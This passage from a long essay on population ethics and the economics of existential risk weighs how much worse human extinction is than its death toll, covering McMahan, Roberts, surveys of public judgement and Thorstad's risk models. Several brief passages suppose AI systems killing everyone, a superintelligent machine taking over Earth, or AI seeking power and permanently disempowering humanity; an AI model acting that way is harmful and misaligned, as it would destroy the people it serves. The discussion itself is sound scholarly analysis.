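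The philosopher David Benatar is more pessimistic still and holds that coming into existence is always a harm. He argues that the pain in a life counts against starting it, but the pleasure does not count in favour, because nobody misses the pleasure if the life never starts. Mogensen answers with two imaginary lives, each in two stages. The first has 1 unit of happiness in each stage and no pain, and Benatar accepts that such a life is no worse than never existing. The second has 5 units of happiness followed by 1 unit of pain. This life seems clearly better than the first, so it can't be worse than never existing either, even though it contains pain.

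A few philosophers have held that only suffering matters. The philosopher R. N. Smart objected that anyone who believes this should welcome a weapon that kills everyone instantly and painlessly. Mogensen notes that the objection overlooks animals, which would go on suffering after humans were gone. Few philosophers now defend the view in this form, though many accept that suffering has some special urgency.

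### Can it be bad never to exist?

Premise 4 conflicts with person-affecting views, which hold that an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. On these views, extinction is terrible for the 8 billion people who die, but it is not worse for the people who would have come later, because they will never exist, so the weight is 1. The philosophers Johann Frick and Elizabeth Finneron-Burns both deny that preventing future births makes extinction wrong. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019) reply to them in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*.

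The view that possible people don't count has trouble explaining why we should avoid creating miserable lives. Suppose a couple know that any child they conceive would live for decades in agony. Nearly everyone agrees that they have a strong reason not to conceive. But the child doesn't exist when they decide, and never will if they choose not to conceive, so on this view it is hard to see what the reason could be.

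Most people respond by treating happy and miserable lives differently. In *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, McMahan (2024) defines this asymmetry as the view that there is a strong moral reason not to create people whose lives would not be worth living, but no moral reason to create people just because their lives would be worth living.

McMahan accepts the first claim and rejects the second. He argues that if a newborn's life would be so bad that someone ought to end it at once, there was already a reason not to start it. Likewise, if a newborn's life would be good enough that someone ought to save it, there was already a reason to start it. The philosopher Christopher Belshaw, whom McMahan is answering, objects to the second inference, arguing that death is bad only for those who want to go on living, which newborns can't yet want. McMahan replies that newborns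 can't want to stop living either, so on Belshaw's reasoning an early death could not be good even for a newborn in agony, and the first claim would fail as well.

Person-affecting views also face the non-identity problem, which arises because many choices determine which people will exist. In McMahan's example, a woman has a condition that would leave any child she conceives now with almost no sense of smell, and so unable to fully enjoy food. If she first takes a medicine for six weeks, her child will have a normal sense of smell. She and her partner are impatient and don't wait. Most people think they should have waited. But if they had, they would have had a different child, and the one they have would never have existed, so their choice did not make that child worse off.

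Large policies have the same effect. A government that lets farmland degrade will change where people live, whom they meet and when they have children. After a century or two, everyone alive may owe their existence to that policy, so none of them is worse off because of it. If an outcome can be worse only when it is worse for someone, then the policy's outcome is no worse, even though these people inherit poor soil.

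Anyone who thinks the couple should have waited already cares about more than whether particular people end up worse off. McMahan tries to extend this to extinction. He argues that if we have a reason to create a child with more good in its life instead of a different child with less, we should have at least as strong a reason to create a good life instead of none, because more good is at stake. A defender of the person-affecting view can answer that nobody has to have children, but those who do should give them the best lives they can. A generation that had no children would not break that rule.

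McMahan concludes that there is a reason to create happy people, but that it is weaker than the reason to help existing ones. Failing to save a drowning child leaves that child worse off, while failing to create a happy child leaves no one worse off, even though the child would have had a good life. However, the reason not to create a miserable person is about as strong as the reason not to harm an existing one. McMahan admits that this view has awkward results. It means that people have some moral reason to have happy children, which most people deny. It may also mean that creating many people whose lives are barely worth living is worse than creating one person whose life is bad.

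### McMahan and Roberts on extinction

In an unpublished 2024 paper, McMahan used these ideas to explain why extinction would be the worst outcome that could realistically happen. Roberts replied at an Oxford conference in June 2025. Roberts agrees that people who might exist matter whether or not they ever do, that they matter for their own sake and not only as contributions to a total, and that a happy life benefits the person who lives it. But to establish that extinction is bad, McMahan also has to show that missing out on existence counts against an outcome as other losses do.

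Roberts offers an alternative, the loss distinction thesis, on which a loss counts against an outcome only if the person who suffers it exists at some time in that outcome. This would justify the asymmetry. A miserable child exists in the outcome where it suffers, but a child who would have been happy never exists in the outcome where it misses out, so only the miserable child's loss counts against an outcome.

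To make the thesis plausible, Roberts imagines holding a kitten, leaving it to a horrible fate, and then trying to make up for this by creating 20 happy kittens. Creating them doesn't seem to make up for anything, and creating 30 or 40 seems no better. If creating a happy life has even a small fraction of the value of saving one, some number of new kittens should presumably be enough.

McMahan offers a counterexample to the view that possible people's future misery counts against creating them but their future happiness does not count in favor. Suppose people can settle a distant planet, and it is certain that very many of the settlers' descendants will have good lives and a much smaller number will have bad ones. On this view, settling the planet is wrong, which seems absurd. Roberts replies that each possible descendant has a high chance of a good life and a low chance of a bad one. Parents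 may take a gamble like that for a child who already exists, so people may take it for their descendants. This would make settling the planet permissible without requiring that one person's happiness make up for another's misery.

Roberts accepts that the settled planet, with its miserable minority, is a worse outcome than the empty one, even though people are permitted to settle it. Some future lives on Earth will surely be miserable too. If the same ranking applies, this reply has the odd result that extinction is a slightly better outcome than survival, and the existential weight falls a little below 1. Roberts still holds that people are permitted to work against extinction, but an evaluator would need a different argument to justify putting domain A first.

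Roberts claims only that McMahan has not ruled out the loss distinction thesis. This seems right, because the non-identity cases show that it matters how well off future people are, but not that it matters whether there are any. McMahan's paper ends with a dilemma. If the reason to create happy people is weak, then the reason to prevent extinction is weaker than many people believe. If it is strong enough to explain why extinction would be so terrible, it also gives people a duty to have children far more often than most would accept.

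### Does the asymmetry favour extinction?

Some philosophers think the asymmetry even implies that extinction would be better than survival. Nils Holtug imagines the last few people on Earth deciding whether to have children. A few of their billions of descendants would be miserable, which would be a reason against creating those people, but the happiness of the rest would be no reason to create them. Pettersson (2013), in *The intuition of neutrality and consequentialist thinking*, also finds it hard to treat creating happy people as neutral without producing reasons to prefer an empty future.

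Mogensen denies that this follows, because a bad thing and a neutral thing need not be bad together. Suppose one person exists and another might. The numbers stand for how well their lives go.

| Outcome | Existing person | Possible person |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 5 | never exists |
| Unequal | 5 | 1 |
| Equal | 4 | 4 |

"Equal" is better than "Unequal" because it has more total well-being and shares it equally. If adding a life worth living is neutral, "Unequal" is not worse than "Alone", so "Equal" can't be worse than "Alone" either, even though the existing person has lost a unit of well-being. The neutral addition has cancelled out that loss. Many good lives can similarly cancel out a few miserable ones, so the argument that the asymmetry favours extinction fails.

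Neutral additions can also cancel out gains. Suppose the existing person gains one unit, reaching 6, and the new person again has 1. An outcome in which both have 5 would be better than this, but by neutrality it is not better than "Alone". So the outcome with 6 and 1 is not better than "Alone" either, even though one person has gained and the other has a life worth living. Mogensen warns that the neutral lives could also cancel out the value of the science and art that later generations would produce, which someone who accepts the asymmetry might count in favor of survival. Survival would then be neither better than extinction, nor worse, nor exactly as good, so no single number could serve as the weight.

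### Reasons that don't depend on counting future lives

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler considers how the prospect of extinction would affect people who are already alive. In his thought experiment, as The New York Review of Books describes it, everyone learns either that a nearby supernova will destroy the Earth in a hundred years or that no more babies will ever be born. No one now alive would have to die any sooner. Scheffler expects that people would still find the news profoundly depressing, because much of what they do depends on others continuing it. Cancer research and political reform would lose much of their point, but friendship and games would not.

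This argument applies most directly to an extinction that people see coming. If AI systems killed everyone in a week without warning, nobody would live through years of pointless work. But each victim may still lose something that a victim of domain B's chemical attack keeps, since a cancer researcher's results are useful after her death only if others survive to use them. The weight is 1.5 if that extra loss is half as bad as dying, and 2 if it is as bad as dying. The reviewer suggests that people who really try to picture imminent extinction may find it more horrifying than their own deaths, which could raise the weight somewhat.

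It would not rise to 1,000, however, because people's need for successors does not extend forever. The review gives the example of the boy in the film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding. People laugh because an end billions of years away does not make homework pointless. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, likewise traces concern about extinction to a personal wish for successors who will think about us and our work. Lenman concludes that, from an impersonal point of view, it does not matter when humanity ends.

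Frick offers a different reason to prevent extinction, which is that humanity is itself valuable and worth conserving. Similarly, someone who loves a language wants people to go on speaking it, but doesn't necessarily want as many speakers as possible. On this view, Parfit's two wars differ clearly, because eighty million survivors could keep humanity going, along with many of its languages, religions and sciences, though a war on that scale would also end many traditions. Mogensen thinks that the case for conserving valuable things supports human survival less than its defenders claim. This case is also hard to turn into a weight, because it provides no rate of exchange between humanity and individual lives.

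There is some evidence that people value humanity's continuation for its own sake. In *Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues asked participants to compare two histories, one with 1 million people alive at any time for 300,000 years and the other with 1 billion alive at any time for 300 years. The total number of people and their happiness are the same in both, so the total view ranks them equally, but participants preferred the longer history.

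Another possible reason is that people today owe something to past generations. Earlier people drained marshes, copied books and wiped out smallpox, partly to benefit later generations. If everyone died, nobody would inherit any of it, whereas the survivors of a war that killed 99% of people could still use and pass on what was left. Torres lists as an open question whether people have obligations to the past that require humanity to survive. Such an obligation is doubtful, because the living never agreed to it and gratitude for a gift does not usually require the recipient to have children who can inherit it.

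Extinction would also end any chance to correct mistakes. Mogensen describes a view on which our present values are surely seriously wrong but are still the best starting point for a morally good future. Ord hopes that humanity will spend a long period reflecting on what kind of future to aim for. Survivors of a war that killed 99% of people could still abandon a cruel practice or discover that a cherished belief was false. But if nobody exists, nobody suffers from the uncorrected mistakes, so the lost chance seems to matter mainly because of the better lives that would have followed. If so, this argument also depends on premise 4. Those who expect people to treat animals ever more cruelly might add that extinction would end such mistakes.

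### The weights these views imply

If lost lives count, the weight depends on two numbers. Let F be the number of good lives that extinction would prevent, and let s be the strength of the reason to create a good life compared with the reason to save one. Then

w = 1 + s × F ÷ 8,000,000,000

Suppose that F is 80 billion, or ten times the present population. That figure is chosen only to keep the arithmetic easy.

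| View | Weight if extinction prevents 80 billion good lives | Effect of a longer future |
|---|---|---|
| Total view (s = 1) | 11 | Weight rises |
| McMahan's weaker reason, with s set at 0.1 | 2 | Weight rises |
| Roberts's loss distinction thesis (s = 0) | 1, or slightly less because some lives would be miserable | Weight stays at 1 or falls |
| Asymmetry, with neutral lives that cancel other goods | No definite number | None that a number could express |
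| Scheffler's reliance on successors | Between 1 and about 2, perhaps a little more | None beyond the next few generations |
| Humanity as something to conserve | Above 1, with no agreed size | Unclear |
| Only suffering counts | Below 1 if the future would contain more suffering than an empty world | Weight falls |

McMahan gives no figure for s, and any choice is uncomfortable. At 0.1, having ten happy children does as much good as saving one life. A lower value would make this easier to accept, but it would also give future lives less weight. The total view avoids choosing a value, since on that view a new life counts as much as an existing one. But it implies that for any population of very happy people, some vastly larger population with lives barely worth living would be better, which Parfit named the repugnant conclusion.

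Only the two views that count future lives can support a very large weight. If extinction would prevent 8 trillion good lives, the weight is 1,001 on the total view and 101 when s is 0.1, but still about 2 on Scheffler's argument. Any weight above 1 is enough to rank domain A above domain B if the two would otherwise tie exactly. Someone who rejects the lost-future argument could therefore still put A first, because extinction would leave nobody to carry on what its victims were doing.

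### How the public judges extinction

Schubert and colleagues tested Parfit's guess about most people by asking participants to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between no catastrophe and 80% or between 80% and 100%. The samples were 1,251 British adults, 855 US adults, 196 Oxford students, and 71 people who regarded existential risk as the most important cause to work on.

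Among the British participants who read the plain version, 83% ranked the outcomes as expected. Of these, 77% judged the first step greater and 23% the second. Other participants read one of four variations. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe left people sterile instead of killing them. A third reminded participants to consider the long-term consequences. In the fourth, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or depression if it survived. The table gives the percentage who judged the second step, from 80% to 100%, to be greater.

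| Version | British adults | US adults | Oxford students | People focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterility | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and overlook the long term unless reminded of it. In support of this, the reminder more than doubled the share who chose the second step in both countries. But participants who got the reminder were also being told what to think about, and half or more of them still chose the first step. The sterility version is close to Glover's pill because nobody dies, and most participants again chose the first step. In the US sample, the difference from the plain version was small enough to be chance. The promise of a very good future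 had the largest effect, but participants were given premise 3 as a fact. They were also told that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, so some may have been responding to that loss and not to the number of happy lives.

In a separate study of 183 US adults, 78% called human extinction bad. When asked whether the world gets better when a happy person comes into existence, participants averaged 4.45 on a 1-to-7 scale, barely above the midpoint. That suggests only weak support for premise 4.

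These results don't show that the public would give extinction no extra weight. Suppose extinction is w times as bad as everyone's deaths alone, and a catastrophe that kills 80% of people does no lasting damage beyond those deaths. If everyone's deaths alone count as 1, the first step, from no catastrophe to 80% dead, counts as 0.8, and the second, from there to extinction, counts as w − 0.8. The second step is greater only when w is above 1.6, so someone who thinks extinction is one and a half times as bad as its death toll would have joined the majority. The question can identify people who give extinction a large extra weight, but it can't distinguish those who give it a small extra weight from those who give it none.

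A survey can't settle who is right either. Participants who scored higher on a short test of reflective reasoning were somewhat more likely to choose the second step, and Schubert and colleagues think this hints that further thought would move people towards Parfit. But Roberts and McMahan have thought about the question for decades and still disagree. The participants focused on existential risk came from a newsletter and social media groups for people who share that concern, so their near-unanimity is not independent evidence. McMahan thinks that common intuitions about creating people are "deeply confused" and that some will have to be abandoned. But philosophers' arguments also rely on such intuitions, so it is useful to know which ones most people don't share.

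In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) found that 63% of a US sample, when asked about extinction alone, agreed that reducing its risk should be the very highest priority of governments and society. When another US sample ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes. The first sample's median estimate of the chance of extinction this century was 5%, but its members thought the chance would have to be 30% for extinction to be the top priority. In a Chinese sample the figures were 15% and 40%.

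Rankings like these mix several judgements. Someone may rank healthcare first because governments know how to improve it, or because sick people need help now, and still agree with Parfit about how bad extinction would be. None of the other seven issues was a terrorist attack or another rare disaster, so the surveys don't show how people would choose between domains A and B.

Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's minds. They asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of 1 million would have to be before preventing it became society's top priority, and then asked the same question about humanity. This lowered the median answer for humanity from 20% to 9.5%. Humanity is about 8,000 times as large as such a city, so someone who multiplied chances by deaths would set a threshold for humanity 8,000 times lower than for the city, even without giving extinction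 any weight beyond the deaths it involves. The exercise did not change how participants divided limited resources between preventing extinction and issues such as healthcare. In another experiment, 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value did not change this either. A public agency that ranked extinction first because of such a calculation would therefore have trouble persuading citizens with the calculation alone.

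## How much more than the deaths could the loss of the future count?

On the total view, the existential weight is 1 plus the ratio of good future lives that extinction would prevent to the 8 billion people alive now. Published estimates of future lives range from about 20 billion to 10³⁶ (1 followed by 36 zeros), so the weight could be as low as 3.5 or higher than 10²⁶. People who agree completely about ethics can still disagree this much because they make different assumptions about how long humanity will survive and where people will live.

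### How many people are still to come?

About 100 billion people have lived so far. The usual way to estimate how many will live later is to multiply the number of people a place can support in a century by the number of centuries they might last there. *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill, points out that a typical mammal species at our stage would last another 200,000 years. At 10 billion lives a century, that gives 20 trillion future lives and a weight of about 2,500.

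Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, collects some larger estimates of how many people could live in the future. The last column below shows the weight if all these people would live unless humanity died out now.

| Scenario | Lives per century | Centuries | Future lives | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth for 1 million years (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10 billion | 10,000 | 10¹⁴ | 12,500 |
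| Earth for 1 billion years (Bostrom) | 1 billion | 10 million | 10¹⁶ | 1.25 million |
| Earth for 500 million years (MacAskill) | 10 billion | 5 million | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 6.25 million |
| Solar system (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10¹⁹ | 100 million | 10²⁷ | About 10¹⁷ |
| Milky Way (Greaves and MacAskill) | 10²⁵ | 100 billion | 10³⁶ | About 10²⁶ |

The Milky Way figure assumes that people settle the galaxy, fill it to capacity and stay for ten trillion years. In *How many lives does the future hold?*, Newberry (2021) averages over more and less expansive futures and arrives at about 10³⁰ lives, or 10²⁸ on very pessimistic assumptions. Most of these lives would be digital minds running on computers. Someone who doubts that such minds would be conscious, or that people would want to create them, should use a much smaller number.

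### A risk in every century

All the scenarios in the table assume that if humanity escapes extinction now, it lasts for the whole period. The philosopher David Thorstad drops this assumption in *High risk, low reward*, using a model that Ord developed. In this model, each century of human life has the same value, v, and humanity has the same probability, r, of dying out in each century. Nothing after extinction has any value.

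Suppose first that people are certain to survive this century. They gain v now. They have a probability of 1 − r of surviving the next century too, (1 − r)² of surviving the one after that, and so on. The expected value of surviving this century, S, is therefore

S = v + (1 − r)v + (1 − r)²v + …

Everything after the first term is the same sum again, multiplied by 1 − r. So S = v + (1 − r)S, which gives S = v/r.

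If people die out this century, the value is 0. An action that lowers this century's risk by an absolute amount f raises the chance of survival by f, so it is worth f × v/r. An action that lowers the risk by a proportion f takes it from r to (1 − f)r. That is an absolute cut of f × r, which is worth f × r × v/r = fv. The r cancels out, so halving a large risk is worth the same as halving a small one.

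To turn this into a weight, suppose that the population stays at 8 billion and everyone lives for 100 years, so each century contains 8 billion lives. If we count the people alive now as the first century's lives, the loss from extinction is 8 billion ÷ r lives, and the existential weight is 1/r.

| | Risk of 20% a century | Risk of 0.1% a century |
|---|---|---|
| Existential weight | 5 | 1,000 |
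| Value of cutting this century's risk by 0.01 percentage points | 4 million lives | 800 million lives |
| Value of halving this century's risk | 4 billion lives | 4 billion lives |

If we count only people alive now, the cut of 0.01 percentage points saves 800,000 lives in expectation. These weights become about 2.5 times as large if we count years of life rather than lives, assuming that people alive today have 40 years left on average and that each future person would live for 100.

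The result is a problem for anyone who argues that preventing extinction matters enormously because the danger is so great. A higher risk means more expected deaths to prevent, but if the risk persists, it also means a shorter future to protect. At a constant 20% a century, humanity will probably die out within the next few centuries even if it survives this one.

In this model, a lower total extinction risk reduces AI's expected deaths but raises the weight by the same factor, so the two effects cancel. Suppose AI accounts for half of the total. If the total is 20% a century, AI's expected deaths are 800 million, and a weight of 5 raises its score to 4 billion. If the total is 0.1%, its expected deaths are only 4 million, but a weight of 1,000 gives the same score. The weight therefore makes the most difference for an optimist. An optimist who used no weight would put AI extinction, at 40,000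 expected deaths a year, just behind weapons and cyberattacks.

Thorstad tests several changes to the assumptions to see whether the weight can be very high even when the risk is high. If value grows steadily, so that the tenth century is worth ten times the present one, the weight at a risk of 20% per century rises from 5 to 25. If value grows with the cube of the number of centuries, as it might if people spread through space in every direction, the weight is about 3,000. But Thorstad doubts that such growth would begin soon enough, since most forecasts show the population shrinking. He also considers reducing the risk in every future century, but a permanent cut from 20% to 18% is worth only five-ninths of a century.

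### If the danger passes

The loss of the future can count for much more than the deaths even when risk is high today, provided the danger is temporary. According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will become very low if humanity survives the present period. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined civilisations that invent world-altering technology and either learn to limit it or perish.

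Suppose the risk is 20% in this century and the next, and 0.01% a century ever after. If people survive this century:

- They gain this century's value, v.
- They have an 80% chance of surviving the next century, worth 0.8v.
- If they do, they can expect another 9,999 centuries on average. An 80% chance of that is worth about 7,999v.

The total is about 8,001v, so the weight is about 8,000. Reducing this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth 0.02 × 8,001, or about 160 centuries of human life. If the risk stayed at 20% in every later century, the same reduction would be worth a tenth of a century.

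The weight depends heavily on how safe the later period is. If the later risk is 0.1% a century, the weight falls to about 800, and at 1% it falls to about 80. The weight also depends on how long the danger lasts. If people face a 20% risk each century for ten centuries before the risk drops to 0.01%, the weight is about 1,350. For 20 centuries it is about 150, and for 50 it is back to 5. Thorstad compares someone with a 20% chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces that chance every day for a year. The first should do almost anything to survive the weekend, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do, and might as well enjoy the time they have.

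### Would the danger pass?

The worked case requires extinction risk to fall by a factor of 2,000 and stay that low. There is reason to doubt this, because people who think the risk is high usually blame powerful new technology, and later technology will probably be even more powerful.

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Ord compares humanity to an adolescent and suggests it may grow more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how this would reduce the risk by so much. Greater unity, for example, would have a limited effect. India and China each contain more than 15% of the world's people. If either country started to care about everyone instead of only its own citizens, the number of people it wanted to protect would grow less than sevenfold, and so would its reason to prevent extinction.

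A second argument, from economics, is that people should spend more on safety as they get richer, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model of economic growth, a society that divides its resources in the best possible way drives existential risk towards zero under some conditions. Thorstad considers this among the best arguments for the hypothesis but raises three objections. In the model, the danger comes from consumption, whereas most of the feared risks come from technology. Safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that can push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one towards it. And real societies don't divide their resources in the best possible way, because each country would prefer others to pay for everyone's safety.

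Space settlement could also protect people, since a supervolcano on Earth would not kill anyone on Mars. But Ord puts all natural existential risk in the next century at about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 6 for existential risk of all kinds. A superintelligent machine that had taken over the Earth could presumably also reach Mars. Settlements many light-years apart might be safe from one another, but building them would take millennia, and if the risk is 20% a century, the chance of surviving even one millennium is about 11%.

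A constant risk is hard to believe too. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, distinguishes dangers that recur for as long as people are exposed to them, such as nuclear war, from dangers that come with a transition. Building the first superintelligent AI might kill everyone, but if people survive, they may not face that danger again. Such a machine may also be impossible to build, in which case that part of the risk never existed. The reply gives a 5% to 10% chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival. That is a personal judgement, but a chance of that size would support a large weight. With a 10% chance of the worked case and a 90% chance that the risk stays at 20% for ever, the average weight is 0.1 × 8,001 + 0.9 × 5, or about 805.

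Uncertainty about the size of a constant risk has much less effect. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.1% in every century, which gives weights of 5 and 1,000. Work that cuts the risk by a given proportion should get a weight of about 10, because it is worth the same in both cases and the average risk is about 10%. Averaging the two weights instead gives about 500, but this ignores how little risk there is to remove if the true figure is 0.1%. The weight can reach the hundreds only if there is some chance that the danger is high now and lower later.

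### Would advanced AI end it?

The most important argument for the hypothesis here is that advanced AI would end the dangerous period. An aligned AI, meaning one that reliably pursues what people intend, might detect new pathogens, prevent wars and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. The researcher Carl Shulman thinks civilisation is more than 50% likely to reach a robustly safe state of this kind. Thorstad mentions the argument in a footnote but doesn't answer it, because he considers the subject too large for one paper.

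David Bernard of the research group Rethink Priorities lists 18 premises that a strong version of this argument may need. Six concern the danger today, including the claim that some AI systems will seek power and permanently disempower humanity. Five concern the safety that AI would bring:

- An aligned AI can deal with the other existential risks.
- It can also stop any misaligned AI that comes later.
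- It stays aligned indefinitely.
- No malicious group ever controls it.
- No unknown danger defeats it.

Five more premises concern how large and how good the future would be, and two are ethical. Bernard doesn't estimate how likely each premise is, but gives an illustration. If all 18 are necessary and independent, and each has a 75% chance of being true, the chance that all are true is 0.56%. At 50% each, it is 0.00038%.

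Multiplying so many chances probably makes the argument look weaker than it is. Bernard warns that the premises are related and that some may be unnecessary. For example, an AI that could stop every misaligned rival could probably stop a terrorist group from making a pathogen. An evaluator estimating only the weight also needs fewer premises. Today's danger determines the probability of extinction, which the evaluator estimates separately, and the total view already settles the ethical premises. For a future on Earth with good lives, only the five premises about safety remain. At 75% each, their joint chance is 24%, and the weight is about 1,900 if AI lowers the risk as far as in the worked case. At 50% each, the joint chance is 3% and the weight is about 255.

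This argument makes the weight depend on how evaluators prevent the catastrophe. If a company learns from a test how to build a safe system, the test may help end the dangerous period. If the test only leads the company to wait a year, people survive that year but the danger remains. The delay is valuable mainly if someone uses it to make the next system safer.

Rethink Priorities also calculated how much the value of reducing extinction risk varies. Muñoz Morán's *The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation* extends Ord's model so that risk and value can change from year to year and a reduction in risk can last for any length of time. In one example, the annual risk is 0.22% for a century, or about 20% in total, and 0.01% after that. If the universe lasts 10,000 years, halving the risk for five years is worth about 28.6 years of the world as it is now.

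Rethink Priorities compares 20 combinations of risk and growth. In some, the risk stays constant or declines gradually, and in others humanity passes through one or two dangerous periods. The value of the same work to reduce risk differs by a factor of about 100 million across these combinations. With one dangerous period, the work is 11 million times as valuable with cubic growth as with no growth. A second dangerous period reduces the value by only about 25%. The reduction in risk also has to last, and Muñoz Morán doubts that large reductions often last more than 50 years.

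A reader of these results objected that the later risk of 0.01% a year, or about 1% a century, is far too high. It leaves a chance of roughly 1 in 10⁴³ of surviving another million years, yet one would expect a civilisation that has already survived for 2 million years to have a decent chance of reaching 3 million. Another reader cited Shulman's suggestion that the long-run risk might be about 1 in a million per century, which would raise the weight in the worked case from 8,000 to 800,000. We can't tell from present evidence which figure is closer to the truth, because nobody has observed a technological civilisation for even a thousand years.

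### Three mistakes in the usual calculations

In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad applies the same reasoning to published calculations. The first mistake is to treat a tiny change in the chance of surviving for a very long time as a tiny change in today's risk. Bostrom multiplied 10¹⁶ future lives by one-millionth of one percentage point and concluded that reducing existential risk by that much is worth at least 100 million lives. But to have even that small a chance of surviving for a billion years, humanity would need to keep its risk below about 2 in a million in every century, so making one century slightly safer isn't enough. That limit is about 100,000 times lower than the 15% to 20% that many researchers estimate for this century.

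The second mistake is ignoring the other ways humanity could die out. Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the value of spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. They assumed 10 billion people would otherwise live on Earth for a million years. Thorstad keeps their other assumptions but adds a total risk of extinction that is the same in every century, and assumes the spending reduces biological risk only in this century. The table shows the results for one of Millett and Snyder-Beattie's three estimates of how often such catastrophes happen.

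| Calculation | Cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Original, with no other extinction risk | $18–$50 |
| Total risk of 1% a century, biological risk cut in every century | $18–$50 |
| Total risk of 1% a century, biological risk cut in this century only | $1,800–$5,000 |
| Total risk of 20% a century, biological risk cut in every century | $7,100–$20,000 |
| Total risk of 20% a century, biological risk cut in this century only | $35,000–$100,000 |

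For comparison, Thorstad estimates that the best global health charities save a year of life for about $100. Many governments pay tens of thousands of dollars to do the same, so the biological programme might still be a reasonable use of public money, even though it no longer looks better than funding those charities.

The third mistake is to assume that people will have as many children as space and food allow. The average woman now has about 2.3 children, down from more than 5 in 1965, and in most rich countries the figure has been below 2 for decades. The demographers Michael Geruso and Dean Spears calculate that if the world average settles at 1.66, only 20 to 30 billion more people will ever be born, even without a catastrophe. The weight would then be between 3.5 and 4.75.

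Even that may be too high for comparing domain A with domain B. If people choose to have few children, the survivors of an attack have no reason to have more to replace the dead, so the two domains tie again, as Alexandrie and Eden argued.

Some groups have more children than others, and their descendants might eventually make up most of the population and raise its birth rate. Thorstad answers that birth rates are falling in those groups too and that children often don't copy their parents' family size. This seems right for the next century or two, but a forecast that birth rates will stay at 1.66 children per woman for a thousand years is as speculative as a forecast that they will recover.

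Thorstad also tests a much more optimistic future. The philosopher Christian Tarsney asked whether $1 million would do more good if a charity spent it on global health or on raising the chance that humanity survives the next thousand years. His model assumes that people then spread through space at a tenth of the speed of light, and it favors spending on survival if the extinction risk is below about 1.34% a century. Thorstad assumes instead that settlers take a thousand years to fill each new planet before anyone moves on to the next star, about five light-years away. The risk then has to be below about 0.145% a century for survival spending to be better. With a risk of 1.34%, health spending does 500 times as much good under Thorstad's assumption.

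The most direct reply is *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, in which the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) argues that these corrections are much too small. If there is only a 10% chance that humanity can ever make extinction risk almost zero, and a 10% chance that nothing else kills everyone before then, the value of preventing an extinction falls by a factor of 100. Likewise, if there is a 1% chance that people will fill the space available to them, their expected number falls by another factor of 100. Dividing 10³⁰ possible lives by 10,000 still leaves 10²⁶.

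This reply works against anyone who takes the corrections as proof that the future must be small. But the weight now depends on a modest chance that some new technology makes humanity almost indestructible, followed by an enormous population in space or on computers, rather than on the ordinary expectation that children will follow their parents for many generations. Someone who thinks that chance is 1 in a billion rather than 1 in 10,000 still gets a weight above 10¹¹, so the size of the chance hardly matters once the numbers are this large. Whether anyone should act on such a weight is a separate question.

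### Discounting future welfare

So far, a life in the year 12,000 has counted as much as a life today. A discount rate reduces the value of future welfare by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At 1% a year, welfare a century from now counts 37% as much as the same welfare today, and at 0.1% a year it counts 90% as much.

In Thorstad's model, let d be the share of value that remains after a century's delay, which is 0.90 at a discount rate of 0.1% a year and 0.37 at 1%. Each century then counts (1 − r)d times as much as the one before it, and the weight becomes 1 ÷ (1 − (1 − r)d). Even if nothing ever threatens humanity again, so that r is 0, the weight cannot exceed about 10.5 at 0.1% a year or 1.6 at 1%. In the worked case, where the danger passes after two centuries, a rate of 0.1% reduces the weight from 8,000 to 8.6.

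Settling the galaxy makes little difference at these rates. Light takes about 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way. If all 10³⁶ of its possible inhabitants lived 100,000 years from now, discounting at 0.1% a year would make them count for less than one person today.

A rate this powerful needs a good justification, and one possibility is that the future might not happen. The Stern Review, a 2006 report on the economics of climate change for the British government, used 0.1% a year to allow for the chance of extinction. That rate is a way of including r, so applying it in a model that already includes extinction risk would count the risk twice. It also assumes that the danger stays constant, and implies that humanity has less than 1 chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000 years.

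The other possible reason to discount later welfare is that it matters less just because it is later. Many philosophers reject this. At a discount rate of 1% a year, saving one life now would be better than saving 20,000 lives a thousand years from now, and it is hard to see why people should matter so much less because of when they live. Someone who feels that future people have a weaker claim could instead discount all of them by the same amount, whenever they live. Bernard notes that the future could still be immensely valuable if each future life counted for 1% of a present one. In the worked case, counting future lives this way gives a weight of about 81.

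Without discounting, the total view supports a weight of about 5 for someone who expects the danger to stay high, and several hundred or more for someone who sees a fair chance that it will pass. Weights in the millions require near-perfect safety for a very long time, or a population far larger than Earth's. Unless otherwise noted, the figures in the table are for a constant population of 8 billion people who each live for 100 years.

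| Assumption | No discounting | 0.1% a year | 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk stays at 20% a century | 5 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| The same, but each century's value grows in proportion to its number | 25 | 13 | 2.0 |
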